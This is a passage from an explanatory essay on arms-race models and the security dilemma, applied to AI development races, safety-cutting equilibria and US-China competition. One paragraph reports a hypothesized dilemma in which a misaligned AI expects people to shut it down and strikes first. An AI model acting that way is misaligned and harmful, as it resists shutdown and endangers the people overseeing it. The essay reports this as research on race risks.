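| 60 | 0.8 | 12 | No |
| 120 | 0.8 | 24 | Yes |

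Two rivals that each build up from 30 to 60 missiles gain deterrence, and they lose it if they disarm back to 30. The build-up has to be fairly even, because if one side had 100 missiles and the other 60, only 10 of the 60 would survive an attack at the lower accuracy.

Better missiles can undermine deterrence even if the number of missiles stays the same, and a larger stockpile can guard against this. Intriligator and Brito similarly argue that the American and Soviet build-up of the 1960s and 1970s made war less likely and protected both sides against improvements in weapons.

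Mayer (1986) objects in *Arms Races and War Initiation* that these results rest on questionable assumptions about when a state would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. In most of Mayer's alternative models, an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace, and mutual disarmament to moderate levels does not make war more likely. Near-total disarmament is still hazardous if security depends on being able to retaliate. In at least one of the models, mutual deterrence may be impossible. It would also be impossible in the example if each missile could destroy more than one of the rival's, since whichever side struck first could then destroy an equal stockpile of any size.

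In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986), Intriligator and Brito answered that any model's results depend on its assumptions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it weakens their historical claim, which requires the assumptions to be true of the two superpowers.

### What AI race models kept

The 2013 AI race model contains a verbal version of Richardson's process. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the Nash equilibrium by repeatedly making small cuts to safety in response to one another, and call this a "ratchet effect". They mention in a footnote that the process could be modeled explicitly, but they solve directly for the equilibrium.

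The report's formulas explain why teams can stop cutting safety before it reaches zero. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the gain from beating a rival equals the level of safety times enmity, because an unsafe AI is less likely to succeed. Each round of cuts therefore makes the next less attractive. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cuts stop at a safety level of 0.5. The burden of arms slows Richardson's states in a similar way, but this is only a resemblance, since the report uses no reaction equations.

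AI research that does use coupled equations of this kind is scarce, and the clearest example is about cyberattacks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, name Richardson and Intriligator and Brito as direct antecedents of their model. An attacker's AI capability C and a defender's stock of preventive measures P change as follows:

dC/dt = C(m·e^(−θP) − d)

dP/dt = p − qC

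Capability grows at rate m without prevention and decays at rate d, and θ measures how strongly prevention slows its growth. The defender adds prevention at rate p, and each unit of capability erodes prevention at rate q by opening new weaknesses.

With m = 0.4, d = 0.1, θ = 1, p = 2 and q = 1, the two sides balance when capability (C) is 2 and prevention (P) is about 1.39, but a small disturbance can carry them away from this point. If prevention starts at 1 and capability at 1.5, prevention grows fast enough that capability eventually declines. If capability starts at 2 instead, it outruns prevention, which falls to zero.

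The attacker and defender here slow each other's growth, whereas Richardson's states spur each other to arm. Richardson's stability test, which requires ab to be greater than kl, still explains the result. Near the balance point, neither side's own stock slows its growth, so the equivalent of ab is zero. The equivalent of kl is positive, so the balance is always unstable.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that neither side in these equations optimizes anything, so the old objection to Richardson applies to their model too. They use illustrative parameters and identify the growth rate of attack capability as the main quantity researchers still need to estimate.

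*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is closer to the version in which states choose how much to arm. It compares how much another unit of attacking AI increases insecurity with how much another unit of defensive AI reduces it. Once the race is under way, attacking AI has an extra advantage because it erodes the defences already in place. The outcome also depends on costs, each side's best responses and the path by which the two sides adjust.

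Mathematicians continue to extend Richardson's equations. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag and a propaganda term, but it models conflict between countries, not AI. A modeller of an AGI race would also have to add a finish line.

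## The security dilemma: racing out of fear of the other side

Richardson's equations assume that states react to each other's arms. The security dilemma offers a reason why even a state that only wants to be left alone might do so. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem a year later. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed the argument in a 1976 book and refined it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which the account below mostly follows.

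The argument starts from the premise that no authority stands above states. No court or police force can make a state keep a promise of peace the way courts can enforce contracts between citizens, so each state has to provide for its own safety.

A government may know that it means no harm, but its rival has no way to check. Even a rival that knew the government's intentions today would have reason to worry because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

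The argument's final premise is that many weapons serve both attack and defence. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening anyone else, but few military precautions are so harmless. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough for that could also seize Germany's colonies and block its trade. Germany therefore had grounds to fear the British navy whatever Britain intended.

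If all three premises hold, one state's precautions make another less safe. The second state arms itself in response, which the first may take as proof of hostility. Both end up paying for more arms without being any safer.

### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis illustrates the problem with a stag hunt in which each state has a reason to race because it fears being left behind. This differs from the earlier stag hunt between two laboratories, where the risk of a shared accident gave both a reason to hold back.

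| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A then expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which requires:

p ≥ 2/3

If A puts the probability at 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though mutual restraint is best for both. B makes the same calculation about A, so each state also has to consider what the other believes about it.

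Any one of these changes lowers the required probability from two thirds to one half: raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5, lowering the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, or raising the payoff for being left behind from 0 to 1. Jervis considers the harm of being exploited, which the last payoff represents, the strongest driver of the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait and reacted to every disturbance.

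Inspections help by giving early warning of cheating. States can also divide a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

States have never had an authority above them, yet some periods have been much more peaceful than others. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser credits Jervis with identifying two variables that explain how the dilemma's severity can change. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to take territory or hold it. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

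An example shows what each variable does. Suppose state B adds 8 units of arms, and defence has the advantage, so each side needs only half as many units as the other has just added to restore its security. A adds 4. If A's new arms could also be used to attack, B adds 2 in response, A adds 1, and the build-up dies out. If attack has the advantage and each side needs one and a half times as many units as the other has just added, the additions are 8, 12, 18, 27 and so on without limit. This is Richardson's stability condition again, but now military technology explains the size of the reactions.

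If A can instead protect itself with fortifications that are useless for attack, B has no reason to react, and the build-up ends after A's first response. This holds whether attack or defense has the advantage. But when attack has the advantage, fortifications may be expensive, and A may decide that threatening B is cheaper.

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
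|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look the same** | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look different** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible and states need to watch for it | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build |

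Jervis places most of history in the top right cell. Europe before 1914 behaved as if it were in the top left. Its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so in a crisis each had a reason to mobilize first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. He argues that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, Europe would have been in the bottom right cell, the safest of the four. Mistaken beliefs about technology can therefore be enough to create a dangerous race.

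Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its cities, each is safe because it could retaliate. If one side shielded its cities, it would threaten the other because it could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are defensive because they are poorly suited to finding and destroying other submarines, so each side can build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

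In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) disputes the claim, standard since Jervis, that an advantage for attackers makes the world more dangerous. Trager uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

### Two models with opposite advice

The security dilemma is the basis of the spiral model, in which states that want only security drive one another into competition. The deterrence model instead attributes war to aggressors whose opponents have not done enough to discourage them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, note that during the Cold War, believers in the spiral model wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while believers in the deterrence model wanted the United States to be tough.

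*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies the same distinction to China and Russia. If they are greedy, meaning they want more than security, the standard advice is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages and show resolve. If they are insecure, the same policy may frighten them into arming further.

Governments have made both mistakes. In 1949, a senator suggested to Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, that only a would-be aggressor had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and said any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks they were more likely to make this mistake because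 they knew how the First World War had begun.

In the stag hunt above, a government should race if it puts the chance of facing a committed aggressor at more than one third, even if it is certain that any other kind of rival would hold back. Below one third, whether it should race depends on how much an insecure rival trusts it.

A later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), suggests when to expect each pattern. If conflict brings small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other, as in the spiral model. Otherwise, toughness encourages the other side to back down, as in the deterrence model. The choice between the two policies may therefore depend on weapons as well as motives.

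### How a small doubt can make everyone arm

It is hard to see why two rational governments would not agree to hold back if both know they are in a stag hunt. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Jervis attributed the spiral partly to irrationality. In their 2004 model, a little uncertainty about the other side's preferences is enough to cause it, even when both sides are rational.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and which only it knows. If it builds alone, it also gains a small amount μ from being ahead. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d. If it expects its rival to build with probability p, it does better by building when:

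c < (1 − p)·μ + p·d

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Governments with costs below 0.4 build regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. Only 5 per cent of governments are like this, but each government knows its rival might be one of them. That risk leads governments with slightly higher costs to build too, which gives the rest more reason to fear that a rival will build.

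| Expected chance that the rival builds | A government builds if its cost is below | Share of governments that build |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.88 | 11% |
| 11% | 1.46 | 18% |
| 18% | 2.15 | 27% |
| 27% | 2.98 | 37% |
| 37% | 3.97 | 50% |
| 50% | 5.17 | 65% |
| 65% | 6.60 | 82% |
| 82% | 8.32 | 100% |

The steps take place in the governments' reasoning, not over time, so everyone builds at once. With fewer committed armers the reasoning takes more steps, but it ends in the same place. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain, however rare committed armers are, if this condition holds for every cost c:

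F(c)·d ≥ c

Here F(c) is the share of governments with costs of c or less. The condition holds when costs are spread evenly, as in the example. It fails when few governments have fairly low costs. Suppose that 5 per cent still have costs below 0.4 but all the others have costs between 4 and 8. Only governments with costs below 0.88 would arm in response to a 5 per cent chance of a hostile rival, and none beyond the first 5 per cent have costs that low, so the fear stops spreading. Mutual restraint is then possible, though a general arms race is still an equilibrium.

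The contagion also requires each government to be uncertain about the other's cost. If one government's cost were high enough and everyone knew it, the other would have little to fear and both could hold back.

### Talk and costly signals

Talking before the decision can help, even though governments can lie without penalty. Every government wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful, but Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages are still informative. Governments with the lowest costs of arming falsely call themselves doves, so that they can arm against an unprepared rival. Those with high costs call themselves doves sincerely. Governments in between call themselves hawks, because they care most about matching what their rival does. If both governments call themselves hawks, both hold back, since each knows that the other is not a committed armer.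 If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, both hold back unless one of them is lying.

The next table shows this equilibrium for the earlier example, with costs again spread evenly between 0 and 8. Without talk, both governments would arm in every row.

| Share of committed armers | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
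| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

The middle column shows the risk of trusting the other side. Baliga and Sjöström give Nazi Germany as an example of a false dove because in 1935 it agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, in a treaty Hitler did not intend to respect. The 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear tests may have been a case of two sincere doves. Talk does not help if each side would gain by striking first whatever the other does, and governments may also ignore each other's messages.

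Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, used models with both greedy states and states that seek only security to study how the second kind can prove their motives through signals that require a sacrifice. Sacrifice alone is not enough. In the stag hunt above, a peaceful state that wins its rival's trust gains 2, because both hold back instead of racing. A greedy state that values racing alone at 5 would gain 3 from winning that trust, so it would accept any sacrifice that a peaceful state would.

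A signal of peaceful intent has to hurt a greedy state more than a peaceful one. For example, dismantling forces that are mainly useful for conquest might reduce a peaceful state's utility by 1 and a greedy state's by 4. Only the peaceful state would then do it. Kydd applied this reasoning to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, points out that such signals can be dangerous, because actions that prove a state's peaceful motives often leave it more vulnerable to an aggressor. If the peaceful state lost more than 2 by dismantling the forces, it would keep them and its rival would learn nothing.

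Scholars disagree about how often states can solve this problem. Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states will compete. Others think a peaceful state can usually find a signal that is convincing but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This counts against the offensive realist view, although the participants were not risking their country's survival.

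### When arming is justified

Some races come from real conflicts of aims, which reassurance cannot remove. The naval race before 1914 is a favourite example of the spiral model, yet even there Jervis accepts that Germany built its fleet to use against Britain.

Researchers have long argued about whether arms races cause wars or prevent them. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks instead whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. If it is, the state should arm, even though arming might provoke a war. A race is dangerous when a state arms although a different policy would have protected it better, because this makes war needlessly likely.

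The stag hunt gives a simple version of the test. If a state has good reason to think its rival is 60 per cent likely to show restraint, it is right to race. If the evidence supports 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing only 2.8, so a state that races anyway is making a mistake. Under this test, whether war or peace follows does not prove whether arming was right. The test is hard to apply because it requires judging what the state could reasonably have believed at the time.

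### The United States, China and AGI

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the security dilemma to competition between the United States and China. They argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, triggering a war, or losing control of the AI it builds. Of these risks, only loss of control is new compared with earlier arms races.

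AI makes some of the dilemma's premises more troubling. Governments can count missiles and planes by satellite, but they can't count AI capability that way, and tests of it are often inaccurate. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead. The possibility of a sudden leap to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, also makes being left behind more frightening. If being left behind were worth −6 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, restraint would be the better choice only if the other side were at least 89 per cent likely to show restraint, up from 67 per cent.

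The risk of losing control weakens the incentive to race, because it makes winning less attractive. Rendall and colleagues also see a possible security dilemma between people and a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. People might fear that the AI was gaining an advantage over them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

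Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a comfortable lead would give it time to spend on safety. In terms of Glaser's test, he was claiming that racing is the best route to security. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not launch a preventive attack and that the United States would actually use its lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Their objection is weaker against a government that has credibly committed to slowing down once it is ahead.

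Contributors to the 2025 Perry World House collection disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. The editors note that the answer depends largely on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. The security dilemma gives some reason to expect this, since a frightened state may not want to reveal that it is behind.

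James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. Both could be right, despite their apparent disagreement, and leaders might then act on an advantage for attackers that does not exist, as they did in 1914.

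### Talk of a race as a cause of one

If beliefs can start a race, talking about one may help start it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could be dangerous even if no such race was under way. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 75 per cent and so prefer to hold back. If speeches about winning the race lower their estimate to 60 per cent, they will prefer to race, even though AI development itself has not changed.

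Talk of an AI race has been common in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In September 2026, the *New York Times* quoted President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite a 2026 chapter by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States. American policy has not consistently matched the talk, since the government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China.

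Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. This is plausible, but they do not show that American rhetoric has already changed a Chinese decision. A secret Chinese programme would also be hard to detect. Records showing that Chinese leaders sped up because of American rhetoric would best support the claim, while signs that they had decided to race before that rhetoric began would most undermine it.

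### Can AI be purely defensive?

Whether AI makes the dilemma better or worse depends partly on Jervis's two variables. Opinion is divided on the first. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers create biological weapons or find the submarines that guarantee nuclear retaliation. They also cite the view that espionage would soon erase any lead. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military competition by showing what AI can do in battle. They think the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

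General-purpose AI looks unpromising on the second variable, whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fort, which can keep an enemy out but cannot move into the enemy's territory. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's computers. One that tracks submarines can protect shipping or threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Even a flawless missile defence would alarm a rival that relies on retaliation for its safety. Narrower uses may be easier to classify. A tool that only strengthens a state's own networks is more like a hardened missile silo, which protects its owner without making a first strike easier.

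In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a related problem. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance with an arms control treaty would mean looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

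This would distinguish military AI from civilian AI, but not offensive systems from defensive ones. A marked military system could still serve either purpose, and an unmarked civilian one could still help an attacker. The marks might still give states some warning of a military build-up, one of the benefits Jervis expected from being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Other writers prefer to steer research towards kinds of AI that favour defenders. Rendall and colleagues think this may be more feasible than limiting AI's capabilities, but say researchers still need to find out whether and how it can be done.

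## The AI addition: cutting safety to win

Rivals in the older models gain an advantage by spending money or building weapons, while developers in the first AGI race model gain one by cutting safety precautions. A developer that skips them is more likely to finish first, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues describe a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

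A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 1, its maximum, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The capability range, μ, determines how much cutting safety affects a team's chance of winning. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.1, this outweighs any rival's lead in capability. If μ is 10, most leads are larger than 1, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

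In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all teams have the same information, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains ε·es/μ. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when:

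s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), so it rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as capability becomes more important.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the ratchet effect stops at a safety level of 0.5, where each team expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that changed its safety to 0.4 or 0.6 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would expect only about 0.24.

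In the second version, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. With two teams (n = 2) and an enmity of 1 (e = 1), each team's safety level is half its capability.

In the third version, everyone knows all the capabilities. The leader gives up just enough safety to stop the second team from overtaking it. If it leads by Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, again capped at 1. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the second team would give up all its safety, which would bring its score to 0.5. The leader has to match that score, so it can keep a safety level of only 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team has less to gain by overtaking, and the leader can keep 0.4.

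The table shows the average risk of disaster with two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when a team knows nothing about its own capability. It then has an even chance of winning, and so of suffering from its own carelessness, while a team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety.

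Which of the other two columns is safer depends on μ and enmity. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When they are public, the leader is reckless whenever another team is close behind. Both situations become rarer as μ rises, but the first does so faster, so secrecy becomes safer than openness. Lower enmity can reverse this, as in the last row. The report's abstract states without qualification that danger increases as teams learn more about each other, but its formulas don't support this at low enmity.

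### Closer to an auction than to a patent race

Armstrong and colleagues do not compare their model with any older one, but their formulas closely match those of an auction. With an enmity of 1, a team's payoff is its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. Safety is the team's capability minus its score, so the payoff is:

(capability − score) × probability of winning

A bidder in a first-price auction has the same payoff as a team, with the item's value to the bidder in place of capability and the bid in place of the score. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and the losers pay nothing. Safety corresponds to the winner's profit. With two bidders whose private values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, the standard solution is for each to bid half its value, just as each team in the second version gives up half its capability.

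The auction also explains why two figures in the table's first row are equal. With private values, the winner's average value is two thirds, and it keeps half of that, one third, as profit. With public values, the winner bids just enough to beat its rival, so it keeps the gap between their values, which also averages one third. Economists call this kind of result revenue equivalence. The equality no longer holds when μ is 2 because safety cannot exceed 1, so a team with a lead of 1.5 cannot use all of it to be more careful.

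Patent racers and Tullock contestants, by contrast, spend resources whether they win or lose. Because of this difference, the 2013 model has no discouragement effect. A team that is behind saves nothing by quitting, because its lack of safety does no harm unless it wins. In the example with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the second team never wins, yet its presence lowers the leader's safety from 1 to 0.2.

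Research spending is also no longer in the model. Every team develops AI at no cost and chooses only how carefully to do it. The model therefore cannot predict how many teams will enter a race, or how a tax on research would affect the race.

The waste also differs, because rivals in Tullock's contest use up resources but leave the prize intact, whereas racing in the 2013 model costs no money but may destroy the prize. With no information and both μ and enmity equal to 1, the expected loss is half the prize for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Contestants in Tullock's raffle happen to spend the same shares of the prize's value. However, only the contestants bear that spending, while an AI disaster may harm everyone.

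### When luck also affects who wins

In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. In their main model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but a state now wins with probability:

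1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the state's score minus its rival's, exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. This is Hirshleifer's difference rule. As m rises without limit, the state with the highest score wins, as in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues liken that limit to an all-pay auction. The highest bidder wins such an auction too, but the losers also pay their bids, whereas in the model only the winner's safety matters.

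More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. The effect is easiest to calculate for two states that know they are equally capable. A small cut in safety, ε, then raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4 and lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 through the added risk of disaster. The equilibrium safety level is therefore 2/(m × enmity). The table applies the model to two states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities.

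| Decisiveness | Risk of disaster when the states are level | Risk when one is ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **m = 4** | 50% | 40% |
| **m = 20** | 90% | 59% |
| **Highest score always wins** | 100% | 50% |

The last column rises and then falls. When m is 20, the leader keeps slightly less safety than it would if the highest score always won, and the more reckless laggard sometimes wins by luck. Similarly, in simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk under public information rises sharply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

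Decisiveness also determines whether openness is safer than secrecy. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

Under openness, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. If the race is not very decisive, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect, because even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. Under secrecy, a weak state never learns that its position is hopeless and may keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that secrecy is never safer than a race in which states don't know even their own capabilities.

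A government that wants to use this result has to judge how decisive its race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that m is hard to measure and suggest using researchers' certainty about the path ahead as a guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the bomb and gave less weight to safety. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in that period, so greater enmity could explain the change.

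In another extension, the loser's safety level also matters, because a state may test a dangerous technology before losing the race, and that test can cause a disaster. Suppose the overall chance of safety depends equally on both states' safety levels. In the no-information example with μ and enmity equal to 1, each state then lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, raising the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. This happens because being careful still reduces a state's chance of winning by as much as before but gives it only half as much protection.

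Research spending is also missing here. The states have fixed resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that in a model with costs, a state's best choice may be to stay out of the race.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI.

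If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, which raises the risk of doom when AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race.

For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and 0 to its rival, doom is worth −10 to each firm, and AGI carries a 60 per cent risk of doom whoever builds it. The winner expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2. The loser expects −6. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it itself. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation, because common rules reduce the pressure on all of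 them.

When each firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. The risk of doom falls if the number of firms is below the critical number and rises if it is above. A likely explanation is that a firm with something to gain from AGI has more reason to protect that gain by spending on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous, even though it would delay AGI. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

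Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful, and a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too.

### How much faster do laboratories go when they race?

Gan quantifies the race in months and probabilities. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among research that makes its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers, with safety research fixed at 5 per cent.

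Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but also means more months with each dangerous system. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize under the same logistic rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, but with arrival dates instead of scores.

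| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **They choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule sets the share that is best for them jointly** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row consists of inputs. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and sets the decisiveness of the contest so that they choose this share. At that level of decisiveness, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The other two rows follow from these inputs and further assumptions, such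 as a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. The calculation therefore estimates how much a common rule would change if a race lasted 18 months and carried a 75 per cent risk, but it is not evidence that a real race would have that length or risk.

The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from how laboratories weigh one more month of delay. A month's delay costs a laboratory 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the gains come later. If its rivals don't wait, it also costs about 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But one laboratory's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. A laboratory will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff, by at least:

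3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825

If a common rule makes all three laboratories wait together, nobody's odds of winning change. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is 1/33 of the reduction needed without the rule.

Racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 6 to 75 per cent. Gan attributes this increase to two causes, the contest for the prize and each laboratory's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. The share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 per cent, which eliminates 91 per cent of the increase. If laboratories first take full account of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then eliminates only the remaining 39 per cent of the increase.

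The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, as in the calculation above. The contest's share averages 65 per cent over both orders. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 per cent when it is removed first, 20 per cent when it is removed second and 44 per cent on average. Whether the contest is the main cause therefore depends on how high the risk is assumed to be.

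If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the other incentives alone would push laboratories beyond the assumed research share, so no contest can explain that share. Gan reports median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, although those estimates are not specifically for a takeoff at full speed.

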